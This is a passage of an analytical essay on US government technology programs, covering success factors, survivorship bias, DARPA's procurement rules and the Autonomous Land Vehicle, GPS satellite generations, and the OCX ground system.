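| Polaris | Success | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Apollo guidance software | Success | Present | Partial | Present | Partial |
| ARPANET | Success | Partial | Present | Present | Present |
| GPS | Success | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Skybolt | Failure | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Manned Orbiting Laboratory | Failure | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
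| ILLIAC IV | Failure | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Failure | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |

These marks are judgments, and some could easily be different. Polaris gets full marks for its mission only from 1957 onward. The ARPANET gets half marks because ARPA's general aims had no end point, although the first contract did. The partnership marks are the least certain, because outsiders can rarely tell how honest a contractor was with a program office. People tend to remember a successful program as better organized than it was, which probably raises the marks in the top half of the table.

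Three of the four successes had a clear mission, and so did three of the four failures, which means a clear mission does not distinguish the two groups. The nuclear aircraft's mission was clear to its engineers, but the Air Force could not decide how it would use the aircraft in a war. A program can have a clear mission by the usual definition and still build something that nobody needs.

The successes do better on the other three conditions. The difference is largest for the team and the budget, each fully present in three successes but only one failure. But the budget also depends more than any other condition on how well the program is doing. A program that keeps failing tests or has lost its purpose will face cuts, so a weak budget may be a result of failure. GPS and the nuclear aircraft both faced attempts to end them, and supporters of each got the money restored.

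ILLIAC IV is the strongest evidence that the four conditions are not enough, since it arguably met them all. The eight programs provide less evidence on whether the conditions are necessary, because none completely lacked any of the four.

The Air Force's C-5 transport plane comes close to being a success without one of the conditions, a close partnership between government and contractor. Robert Charles, the official who designed its contract in the 1960s, wanted to get away from the "fuzzy notion that the Government and industry should be 'partners.'" The Air Force set a price in advance and was supposed to leave Lockheed alone to meet it. As Lofgren tells it, the government then wrote more than 1,500 pages of requirements, and the five competitors replied with 240,000 pages. An Air Force official later disclosed a $2 billion overrun. But Lockheed built the plane and the Air Force flew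 it for decades, so the program succeeded by the looser standard, though the C-5 was a much smaller technical advance than Polaris.

Comparing types of contract does not settle the matter either. Frederick Moore, a RAND economist whose 1962 study Lofgren describes, compared 2,501 contracts that paid costs plus a fixed fee with 290 that rewarded contractors for spending less than a target. Fewer than 5 percent of the first kind came in below the expected cost, compared with 74 percent of the second. Moore could not tell how much of the difference came from better work, because contractors bid low to win the first kind of contract and negotiated high targets for the second.

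### Rival explanations

Whether the technology was ready explains several of the outcomes better than the four conditions do. It accounts for the difference between ILLIAC IV and the ARPANET, which the table cannot explain. It also fits Marshall and Meckling's finding that programs requiring large technical advances had much higher cost factors. Polaris's designers depended on a warhead that did not exist in 1956, but Teller's prediction of it proved correct. The designers of the nuclear aircraft needed much lighter shielding and never got it.

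The period may have been unusually favorable. The economist Frederic Scherer, quoted in Lofgren's *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (2018), thought that revolutions in weapons were "largely concentrated in the 1940s and the 1950s." He found the programs of the 1960s disappointing because they dealt with the small, stubborn problems that remained. Favorable timing would help explain the success of Polaris, and perhaps of Apollo, which used rockets and guidance systems developed by missile programs. It explains less about the ARPANET and GPS, which came later and did not depend on a new kind of weapon.

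But whether a technology is ready also depends on how much managers choose to attempt. ARPA could have asked for a more advanced switching computer, and the Navy could have insisted on the full range for its first missile. A good program office may succeed largely by knowing which parts of a design are safe to depend on. This skill is close to what people mean when they credit a small expert team, but such a team can still choose badly, as ILLIAC IV's did.

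Patrons helped all four successful programs. Burke supported Polaris, for example, and Pentagon officials rescued GPS. But the nuclear aircraft also had patrons in Congress, who kept it going for years after it had lost most of its purpose. A patron seems to affect how long a program lasts more than whether it works. The extra time helps if the idea is sound but slow to develop, as with GPS, and wastes money if the idea is unsound.

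**Parallel designs** saved the upper stage of the Polaris A2 and gave GPS a working clock. Lofgren credits much of Polaris's success to this variety and to rapid testing. The program's managers made no detailed plans until they had solved many of the technical problems. The nuclear aircraft also had two competing engines, but the weight of the shield was a problem for both. A backup design helps only if it doesn't share the weakness that makes the first one fail.

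A committed buyer can matter more than the quality of the work. CSBA describes two light fighters that Northrop developed with its own money. The first, the F-5, sold more than 2,200 units, largely because the government wanted a cheap fighter to supply to allies. Northrop later spent about $1.2 billion on the F-20 but built only three, because the Reagan administration decided to let other countries buy the more advanced F-16. Polaris had a committed buyer in the Navy. GPS had no eager customer for years, however, so a program can succeed without one if somebody pays for it until customers appear.

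**Luck** is the hardest of these to measure, but MIT's Whirlwind computer shows how much it could matter. The project began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Jay Forrester, who led it, first planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million, according to the National Research Council. By 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The office planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951.

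In August 1949, however, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the Air Force now needed a fast computer to track bombers. It took over much of the funding, and Whirlwind became the starting point for the SAGE air defense network. If the test had come a few years later, historians might well remember Whirlwind as a badly controlled government project. Forrester could not have planned on the Air Force's need, but he still deserves credit for building a computer fast enough to meet it.

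Bad luck could also ruin a sensible program. Marshall and Meckling note that around 1950 American planners did not foresee how hydrogen bombs would change the value of ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile carrying a hydrogen bomb did not have to be very accurate, which made slower weapons such as the Snark much less attractive, however well they were managed.

### What a list of successes can show

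Survivorship bias can badly mislead someone who studies only successes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government starts 100 programs, 60 of which have all four conditions. In the first case below, every program has a 20 percent chance of success, so the conditions have no effect. In the second, the conditions double the chance of success from 12.5 to 25 percent.

| | Conditions do nothing | Conditions double the chance |
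|---|---|---|
| 60 programs with the conditions | 12 succeed, 48 fail | 15 succeed, 45 fail |
| 40 programs without them | 8 succeed, 32 fail | 5 succeed, 35 fail |
| Share of successes with the conditions | 12 of 20, or 60% | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Share of failures with the conditions | 48 of 80, or 60% | 45 of 80, or 56% |

In the first case, a historian who studied only the 20 successes would find the conditions in most of them and might conclude that the conditions caused the success. But they are common among successes only because they are common among all programs. In the second case, the conditions do help, and the historian would find them in 75 percent of the successes. Even so, three in four programs with the conditions fail, so a government that copied them exactly should expect to fail most of the time.

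The same point can be put as a formula:

odds of having the conditions among successes = odds among all programs × (success rate with them / success rate without them)

In the example, the odds that a program had the conditions are 60 to 40, or 1.5, among all programs. If the conditions do nothing, the ratio of success rates is 1 and the odds among successes are also 1.5, or 60 percent. If the conditions double the success rate, the odds among successes rise to 3, or 75 percent. A list of successes gives only the left side of the formula. Calculating the ratio on the right also requires knowing how common the conditions were among all the programs the government started, which nobody seems to have counted.

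Four successes are also a small sample. Even if all four programs fully had the conditions and were independent of one another, they would be only modest evidence that the conditions help. If the conditions do nothing, the chance that all four successes would have them is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. If the conditions double the success rate, the chance is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, which is about 2.4 times as high. If 90 percent of all programs had the conditions, rather than 60 percent, that ratio would fall to about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The real evidence is weaker still, because only Polaris clearly had all four conditions and the programs shared people and institutions.

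Studying four failures that had clear missions and expert teams can mislead in the same way as studying four successes. Even where the conditions double the chance of success, 56 percent of the failures have them. ILLIAC IV therefore shows that the conditions do not guarantee success, but not that they are useless.

Better evidence would come from a list of every program an agency began in a given period, scored by people who did not know how each ended. Peck and Scherer's 12 programs and Marshall and Meckling's 22 come closer to this, since neither group consists only of famous successes. But both studies measured costs and delays and did not test the four conditions.

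### The dispute over the entrepreneurial state

Economists have had a similar argument about government and innovation in general. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato argues that the American government has often taken the largest risks, when private investors would not, and has created whole new markets as a result. She rejects the common view that the state should only correct market failures, for example by paying for basic research that companies neglect. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, GPS, touchscreens and a voice assistant, all developed from work funded by public agencies.

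Mazzucato also argues that the public takes the risks while private investors get most of the rewards. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel company that went bankrupt two years later. It also lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid the money early. Taxpayers covered the loss on Solyndra but earned only interest on the loan to Tesla. Mazzucato thinks the government should sometimes take shares in the companies it supports, so that gains from the successful ones can cover losses on the others.

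Her critics say that she chose her cases because they had turned out well. Alberto Mingardi made this argument in the *Cato Journal* in 2015, and he and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey developed it in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They also object to calling the state an entrepreneur when officials did not foresee the products that later made their research valuable. ARPA did not fund the ARPANET for online shopping, and the Pentagon did not build GPS for telephones. In the critics' view, private companies saw these uses and turned the inventions into products people wanted to buy.

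The objection about foresight is fair, but it matters less than the critics suggest, because government funding can make an invention possible even if officials don't predict all its uses. The more serious objection is that the inventions might have appeared without that funding. Time-sharing, for instance, would probably have spread without IPTO, only a few years later. The case for the government is stronger for GPS, since no company in 1973 could have paid for 24 satellites and then charged people for receiving the signal.

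Weapons are a poor test of whether governments innovate better than markets. Peck and Scherer concluded that a normal market could never supply advanced weapons, because they cost too much for private firms to finance, the technical and political risks were too great, and there was only one real buyer. The success of Polaris shows that a state can develop a weapon, but nobody else would have paid for it, so there is no private program to compare it with.

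Mazzucato accepts that the state often fails and replies that this is normal for anyone who invests in new technology. A venture capitalist expects most investments to lose money and hopes a few will pay for the rest. On this view, critics who point to Solyndra or ILLIAC IV are as selective as they accuse her of being, and the right test is the total return on everything the government funded.

The success rate can be the wrong measure because it ignores how much each success is worth. If an agency spends $100 million on each of ten projects, and nine return nothing but one returns $3 billion, it has tripled its money. If another agency spends the same amount and has five successes worth $150 million each, it gets back only $750 million of its $1 billion. The first agency has done much better, even though it has nine failures to explain to Congress and the second has five.

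The American record looks good by this measure. The government had spent about $8.3 billion on GPS by 1995, and the 2019 estimate of its economic benefits is more than $1.4 trillion. The nuclear aircraft, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory and ILLIAC IV together cost around $2.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. Even after a large adjustment, the benefits of GPS would cover that cost many times over.

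But this calculation depends almost entirely on one program. GPS and a few well-known failures are still a selective sample. A fair total would cover all the military research of the period, most of which was never meant to produce economic benefits, and would subtract whatever people would have gained without it. It would also have to put a value on submarines that never fired their missiles, which is very hard to do.

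The portfolio argument can also become an excuse for never canceling a program, since a supporter can always describe the latest failure as a necessary step toward some future success. Private investors limit their losses by refusing to put more money into a company that is doing badly. ARPA limited its losses on ILLIAC IV by paying for only a quarter of the machine, but the nuclear aircraft program continued for years after many people in the Pentagon had stopped believing in it.

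The argument also works much better for an agency with many small projects than for one with a single large program. IPTO spent $31 million on a disappointing supercomputer and still had the ARPANET. Raborn's office had only Polaris, and if the missile had failed, the Navy would have had no other project to make up for it.

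## How procurement law and oversight changed ARPA, 1969 to 1993

IPTO could survive a disappointment like the ILLIAC IV supercomputer partly because its directors could start and stop projects with little outside review. Congress and ARPA's own leaders took away some of that freedom between 1969 and 1984. Many people who worked with ARPA before and after the change say the new rules made it slower and less creative. They are probably right that the rules slowed it down, but the best-documented project of the later period got into trouble mostly for other reasons.

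### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, *Public Law 91-121* barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." This rule, known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, was awkward for IPTO, whose directors had mostly judged projects by whether they would make computers more useful to anyone.

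The Pentagon ordered its managers to write a statement of military purpose for every research project but never defined the key words. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* reports that officials admitted almost any project could pass if its manager used the right phrases. Even so, the armed services disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 projects under review across the Pentagon. The Navy ended its research on preventing tooth decay after 14 years because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough to benefit.

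ARPA reviewed 403 projects and disqualified none. Its director told Congress that he had already steered the agency toward military needs in 1967 and 1968, so the law mainly required him to put each project's purpose in writing. But GAO thought a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists might belong at the National Science Foundation.

The amendment therefore ended no ARPA project directly, but it affected what the agency funded next. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) quotes Lawrence Roberts, who was running IPTO, recalling "considerable paperwork" and a need to add development work that was easier to defend. But Roberts said the agency found extra money for this work and did not cut his basic research. Congress later softened the rule and then dropped it, though Telepolis argues that the pressure for practical results remained.

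### George Heilmeier's directorship

George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pushed the agency further toward practical uses than the law required. He thought it had drifted too far into general science and mocked it as "NSF West." He expected managers to answer six questions about each project, including what the limits of existing technology were, how the result would likely be used and how to measure progress before the project ended. The questions were reasonable, but he applied them strictly.

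Heilmeier also reduced IPTO's independence. Its directors had usually chosen their own successors, but when Licklider left for the second time, Heilmeier picked David Russell, an Army colonel he thought he could work with.

This did not last long. The next director, Robert Fossum, wanted Robert Kahn, one of the ARPANET's designers, to run IPTO. Kahn agreed in 1979 on the condition that DARPA spend more on basic computing research, and by 1982 the office's budget had reached $82 million. DARPA's freedom has varied with its directors and the political mood, so it is hard to describe the change as a simple decline.

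### Starting a project before and after 1984

In July 1984 Congress changed how the whole government bought goods and research. The *Competition in Contracting Act of 1984* required "full and open competition," meaning that any qualified organization could bid. Charles, in *'84 Law Angers Defense Contractors*, describes the law as an attempt to end "sweetheart" deals between the Pentagon and its contractors.

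In the 1960s IPTO had usually settled a project with the researchers before their proposal arrived. After 1984 the usual route was much longer:

1. The manager wrote a description of the work that did not favor one bidder.
2. For a contract above $10,000, the agency published a notice, waited at least 15 days before asking for bids, and then gave bidders at least 30 days to reply.
3. Reviewers judged the proposals only on the factors the agency had announced.
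4. A losing bidder could protest to the head of GAO, who had up to 90 working days, or about four months, to decide. The agency usually could not award the contract in the meantime.

There were exceptions, including one for unique, unsolicited research ideas. But an official had to justify each exception in writing, and the agency's senior procurement executive had to approve those above $10 million.

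*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's computing program in these years, argues that the worst effect was on managers' conversations with researchers. Managers had planned their programs through constant talks with researchers, which could now look like collusion. However, the Act's sections on competition regulate discussions after proposals arrive, and they require agencies to do market research beforehand. Some of the damage may therefore have come from officials' caution rather than the law's wording.

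DARPA also changed its practice before the law changed. In January 1984 its director, Robert Cooper, ordered the staff to hold competitions whenever possible. He could see that Congress wanted more competition, and he also thought the agency would soon be spending too much on computing to distribute the money through an "old-boy network."

The dates of a few contracts give some idea of the delay.

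| Work | Request or first notice | Contract | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET switching computers | July 1968 | January 1969 | 5 to 6 months |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, main contract | January 1984 | August 1984 | 7 months |
| Vision research, first contracts | January 1984 | January 1985 | 12 months |
| Vision research, MIT contract | January 1984 | August 1985 | 19 months |

ARPA had also held a competition for the ARPANET, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which differ by only a month or two. The vision contracts took much longer. DARPA held the vision competition at the end of August 1984, and the remaining 5 to 12 months went to clarifying bids, paperwork and negotiation. The 45 days of required waiting explain only a small part of the delay.

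Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's research on computer designs, found a way to work within the rules. He described a broad area of interest rather than a specific product and let researchers propose their own ideas, a method Roland and Shiman call a cross between a request for proposals and "a fishing expedition." DARPA's contracting agents talked to the bidders for him so that he could still judge their proposals fairly. His method developed into the **broad agency announcement**, which the whole agency adopted. It suited the 1984 Act, which counted a general request for basic research proposals as competition if scientists reviewed the proposals.

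The early competitions brought in few new people. Squires's first call attracted 92 proposals, but five of the six contracts he awarded in 1984 went to projects DARPA already knew. The sixth went to Thinking Machines, a start-up that built an important parallel computer, the Connection Machine. A call for research on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, drew 72 proposals, but DARPA awarded only one contract in that field in 1984, and it was not for any of the 72. Managers evidently knew their fields well, but Squires might have missed Thinking Machines without an open call.

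### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, hoping to achieve machine intelligence by improving chips, computer designs and AI software at the same time. The agency spent $49.1 million on it in 1984, $62.9 million in 1985, and more than $1 billion in total by 1993, according to War on the Rocks.

Kahn mainly wanted to advance the underlying technology, while Cooper wanted military applications that would create demand for it and be easier to sell to Congress. They settled on one application for each service: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle management systems for the Navy.

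The plan was seriously flawed because work on the applications began at the same time as the research they depended on. Nobody had worked out what would happen if, say, the vision research ran late. Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, the computer scientist who had been organizing the program, all left DARPA between March and the fall of 1985, and for more than a year the initiative had no clear head. In 1986 DARPA merged IPTO into a new office.

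### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Army's vehicle had to find its way using a video camera and other sensors. In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Universities and other firms would do the computer vision research under separate contracts.

Clinton Kelly, who organized the project, asked vision researchers how fast they could progress and then "sort of added twenty percent." They objected, and he accepted a compromise that they still thought was too hard. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need a computer that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers in 1983 ran 30 to 40 million, so the project needed one roughly 250 to 3,300 times as fast and small enough to fit on board.

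DARPA then added a public demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta bought most of the parts ready-made and passed the test. The vehicle followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier self-driving vehicle.

Going faster on more difficult roads was much harder. Shadows, tracked-in dirt and the low autumn sun caused errors in the vision system. One program for finding the road worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. The company always had a new demonstration approaching, so it concentrated on whatever would pass it. In the two months before one demonstration, its engineers ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for trying the universities' experimental software.

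Researchers at the University of Maryland cared more about particular problems, such as recognizing an intersection, than about controlling a whole vehicle. Carnegie Mellon wanted to build complete systems but feared becoming a subcontractor for Martin Marietta's demonstrations, so it proposed a cheaper vehicle of its own, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. Researchers could ride in it and test risky ideas at low speed, with no reporters watching.

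Gilliam's criticism that Martin Marietta met its benchmarks with as little new technology as possible is fair for the first two years but too harsh for the whole project. By 1987 the vehicle carried an advanced parallel computer and some of Carnegie Mellon's software. That summer, with planning software from Hughes, it became the first self-driving vehicle to cross open country on a route it had chosen itself. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in outdoor self-driving.

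In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers an hour, well above the required 10. The next day a review panel visited the site. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle only for experiments. By then the agency had spent over $13 million on it, and the Army had shown little interest.

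### How much the rules were to blame

Procurement rules did not determine Kelly's milestones, require the early demonstration or cause work on the vehicle to start before the research it needed. The 1984 Act cannot explain how the project began either, because DARPA published the first notices six months before the Act became law. Cooper's own order to hold competitions is a more likely explanation.

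Competition made the project harder to coordinate. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research, could no longer agree with the researchers in advance on who would do what, because they were now rivals. He ended up with about a dozen contractors whose hardware and software often did not work together. Contracting was also so slow that MIT officially joined three months after the first demonstration. But Ohlander still had some discretion. In 1985 he used leftover money to add General Electric and Honeywell, which had both lost the original competition.

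Other work under the same rules went better. Strategic Computing's research on speech recognition beat its numerical targets, and by the end of the program its systems could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Barry Leiner managed DARPA's research on joining networks, which contributed to the internet. He declined Strategic Computing money because he feared that such a large program would attract scrutiny and opposition. Both cases suggest that the readiness of the technology and the pressure for visible results mattered more than the contracting rules.

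### What participants remember

Veterans of the ARPANET tend to think the rules mattered much more. Frank Heart, who led the project at Bolt Beranek and Newman, complained in 1990 that officials who did not understand a technology wrote long lists of requirements and then chose "the low bidder of the silly bids." But Heart was talking about government computing in general, and he still liked working with DARPA.

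His colleague Alexander McKenzie said the company had picked a Honeywell computer for the network because it was good enough, and he thought a formal competition would have added three months. He wanted the government to return to "accountability for the results, rather than accountability for the pennies," though he accepted that larger projects needed closer financial control.

DARPA's own managers disagreed about the new contracting rules. Paul Losleben, who ran its chip research, said he had twice his earlier budget but was "accomplishing less" because he could no longer shape the program with researchers. Ohlander, whose budget grew from $14 million to $55 million in two years, found the rules acceptable. His biggest problem was hiring people fast enough to manage the money.

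These recollections are good evidence of how the work felt but weak evidence of what caused the results. Heart and McKenzie were contractors who had done well under the old system, and researchers whom IPTO never contacted might remember that system less fondly. Ohlander and Losleben also worked in different fields. Even Roland and Shiman, whose study DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, never got full access to the agency's files. Defenders of competition also rely on experience. A contributor to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) writes that competition often saves money and produces new ideas without adding much time.

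### Copying the ARPA model

Several later agencies have tried to reproduce ARPA's success, but ARPA worked differently at different times. Advocates of the "ARPA model" usually stress program managers' freedom to pursue their own ideas. Gilliam points out, however, that in IPTO's early decades the director often supplied the vision and managers decided how to carry it out. Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, often refused to fund a project until one of the armed services had promised to continue it, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

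In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), the economists and policy researchers Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney define the ARPA model by its flexible administration and by program directors with the authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it works best for a young technology that has a lot of room to improve, serves a definite mission and gets too little support from existing institutions.

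Agencies modeled on ARPA have had mixed results. HSARPA, which Congress created for homeland security in 2002, never gained much independence within its department. ARPA-H, for health research, dates only from 2022. The best evidence concerns ARPA-E, which began funding energy research in 2009. Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar companies. The ARPA-E companies produced more patents, but they were no more likely than other clean-energy start-ups to survive, raise venture capital or find a buyer.

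One likely reason is that ARPA-E has no equivalent of the armed services, which can buy what DARPA develops. But the services are not always willing to buy, as DARPA found when it built the Army a vehicle the Army had not asked for.

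## Whether American state capacity for technology has declined since the Cold War

Many admirers of Polaris and Apollo doubt that the American government could repeat them, because they think state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, has fallen since the Cold War. They usually blame more procedure and litigation, the loss of in-house engineers, limits on federal pay, mergers among contractors and weaker political agreement. These complaints all have some basis, but it is harder to show that any of these changes made the government worse at developing technology, as the argument over DARPA's contracting rules illustrated.

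### Slower programs and a smaller share of research

The best evidence for a decline is that weapons take much longer to develop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures the time from a program's start until some military units can use the system. The 43 major programs that had reached that point took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take 149 months. The average will probably rise, because six programs with long delays do not yet have new dates.

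Marshall and Meckling's dates for ten systems of the 1950s imply that the systems took roughly six years from start to finish. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may count a program's start differently and modern weapons contain far more software, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Cost control does not show the same decline. Large overruns were already normal when Peck and Scherer wrote. Recent official figures often show smaller overruns, but mostly because they are measured against later cost estimates.

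Federal spending on research and development fell from almost 2 percent of the economy in the mid-1960s to well under 1 percent by the early 2020s, but the amount spent rose even after inflation because the economy grew so much. Businesses now pay for most American research, so the government has less influence over research as a whole, but that does not mean it has become worse at running a project.

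People who believe in a general decline often cite Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow's *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), which compares what states spent on each new mile of Interstate highway over several decades. The cost per mile, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, and neither harder terrain nor the price of labor and materials explained much of the rise. Brooks and Liscow suspect that richer residents demanded more expensive roads, and that new laws and court decisions around 1970 gave residents more power to get them. But this increase happened during the Cold War, while the Air Force was developing GPS, and satellites have no nearby residents who could object to their routes.

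### Testing the proposed causes

If procedure is the problem, programs should need more approvals than they once did. Inside GNSS's *GAO Watchdog Report* lists eight organizations that managed military space acquisitions, eleven that oversaw them and six that helped set requirements. On Polaris, Raborn reported directly to Burke. But there is no similar count for the 1950s, and Polaris was unusually free of interference even then.

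A better test is to remove some of the procedure, as the Pentagon does with its "middle tier of acquisition," which exempts programs from some of the usual requirements so that they can finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and many of them struggled to finish in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full production within five years. Cutting procedure evidently does little to help a program that depends on technology that does not yet work, as ILLIAC IV did.

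Protests against federal contracting decisions filed with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) fell from about 2,800 cases in fiscal 2016 to about 1,800 in fiscal 2024. But a single dispute can still delay a major project. In 2021 Blue Origin challenged NASA's choice of SpaceX to build a lunar lander, first at GAO and then in court, and held up much of the work for about six months.

The loss of government staff is easier to document, at least since 2025. Between January and June of that year, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a program that paid them to resign. Of the 48 weapons programs GAO asked about staffing, 40 reported problems. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of them, which left it about a quarter smaller. Another said that new hires from outside the government need eight months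 to a year before they can contribute, partly because of security clearances.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. The office's remaining staff warned that the military services could use faster acquisition routes to avoid legally required tests.

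These cuts cannot explain problems that began ten or twenty years earlier, and GAO says the cuts' full effects are not yet known. A 2003 study for the Defense Science Board, which GAO cites, had already found that the government's ability to manage space programs had "seriously eroded," particularly among program managers.

Pay is one likely reason. In 2025 the main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200, far less than a leading software company pays an experienced engineer. The Congressional Budget Office found that in 2022 federal employees with doctorates or professional degrees earned almost 30 percent less than similar workers in the private sector. The gap had been about 24 percent in the early 2010s. But Bell described the same competition for talent in 1962.

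Mergers have clearly reduced the choice of contractors. By the Pentagon's count, the number of leading aerospace and defense companies fell from 51 in the 1990s to five. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that the mergers led to less competition and more cost-reimbursement contracts, but found no evidence that they made major weapons more expensive. Mergers can also disrupt a program already under way, as happened with the next generation of GPS satellites.

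Political agreement is hard to measure. Congress has not passed all its regular spending bills on time since fiscal 1997, and the delays make planning harder. But earlier governments also canceled large programs, and GPS repeatedly came close to losing its funding in the early 1980s.

### Two generations of GPS satellites

The Pentagon replaced different parts of GPS by different methods, which allows a comparison within a single system. In 1996 the Air Force hired Rockwell to build a new generation of satellites, GPS IIF. Officials at the time believed private companies could manage such work better than the government, so they gave Rockwell full responsibility for integrating the system and meeting the requirements, an approach they called Total System Performance Responsibility.

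GAO found that the Air Force relaxed its specifications and inspections, and that the contractor used poor-quality parts that failed in tests. Boeing bought Rockwell's space business soon after the award, then merged with McDonnell Douglas and later bought Hughes's satellite business. The work moved to a new plant after each of the last two deals, and many experienced people left. A program official said the contractor had managed to "lose the recipe" for the satellite. The Air Force also added new signals after signing the contract. The program had seven managers, the first five of whom stayed only a year each, whereas Levering Smith spent 21 years at the Special Projects Office.

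The expected cost of the GPS IIF program rose from $729 million to about $1.6 billion, and its first satellite launched in May 2010, almost three and a half years late. A former deputy director of the GPS office told GAO that earlier GPS programs had succeeded because they never added major changes midway, kept more people at the contractors' plants and were willing to fire contractors. He was probably right about the close supervision, but wrong that earlier programs avoided major changes, since the original GPS program added a lot of work during its first phase.

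For the next generation, GPS III, the Air Force went "back to basics." GAO (2010) reported that the program was using mature technology, keeping its requirements stable and watching its contractor, Lockheed Martin, more closely. Even so, the first satellite, which the Air Force had expected to be ready in April 2014, did not fly until 2018. All ten satellites eventually reached orbit, the last in April 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

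The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, stopped overseeing GPS III in July 2025. Its *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* says this was because the program had become stable and had no major upgrades planned. But the office had just been ordered to cut most of its civilian positions, so its decision is weaker evidence of the program's success than the working satellites are.

### The OCX ground control system

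The clocks on GPS satellites drift and their orbits change slightly, so a control station in Colorado tracks the satellites and regularly sends them corrected data. The Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was supposed to do this for both old and new satellites. It would also have improved protection against cyberattacks and given full control of the new civilian signals and of M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam.

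Northrop Grumman and Raytheon built competing prototypes from 2007, under contracts worth about $160 million each. In February 2010 the Air Force awarded Raytheon an $886 million development contract. The Air Force expected the main software, Block 1, in August 2015 and the rest, Block 2, in March 2016. The often quoted starting price of $3.7 billion comes from an official 2012 estimate for the whole program, including earlier research and the government's own costs.

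GAO's *GPS* (2015) traces much of the trouble to decisions made before Raytheon wrote most of the code. The Air Force awarded the contract before the formal review that authorizes development and before completing a preliminary design. It did so because it thought the prototypes had already reduced the risk, and because it wanted to save money by dropping one contractor and to keep up with the satellites. The preliminary design review in August 2011 covered only two of the eight planned rounds of software. Raytheon had barely begun to design the other six and later pushed difficult work into them.

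The misunderstanding over cybersecurity was even bigger. The Pentagon had often waived some of its security rules for earlier programs, so Raytheon assumed it would do so again, but the Air Force waived none. Raytheon officials said they did not understand how much work this involved until as late as 2013. The company had also used open-source software without properly checking its security, and had to redo a good deal of work.

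Meanwhile, the design kept changing. Because Block 1 would be late, the Pentagon ordered a smaller Block 0 that could launch and test the new satellites but not operate them. Raytheon had to reorganize its software plan two years into the job. The company estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements had changed by mid-2012.

Raytheon's programmers worked on computers with different hardware, operating systems and settings, so software that ran on one often failed on another. At one point Raytheon had 18 of these development environments and was throwing away about a third of its work, according to Inside GNSS's *GAO Report*. The commercial products inside the system also received about 20 software patches a week, some of which caused new problems. After a pause to fix the underlying causes, Raytheon was still finding defects faster than it could correct them.

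Independent reviewers recognized early that the schedule was unrealistic, as GAO's record of the forecasts for Block 1 shows.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected delivery of Block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Original contract | August 2015 |
| October 2011 | Independent reviewers | November 2016 to March 2017 |
| July 2012 | Air Force | February to October 2016 |
| March 2013 | Independent reviewers | February to July 2018 |
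| September 2013 | Air Force | December 2016 |
| June 2014 | Air Force | November 2018 |

The Pentagon therefore had plenty of oversight and some fairly good advice, but it treated the reviewers' findings as nonbinding. The Air Force kept giving its superiors more optimistic dates, with little of the candor Wertheim remembered from Polaris.

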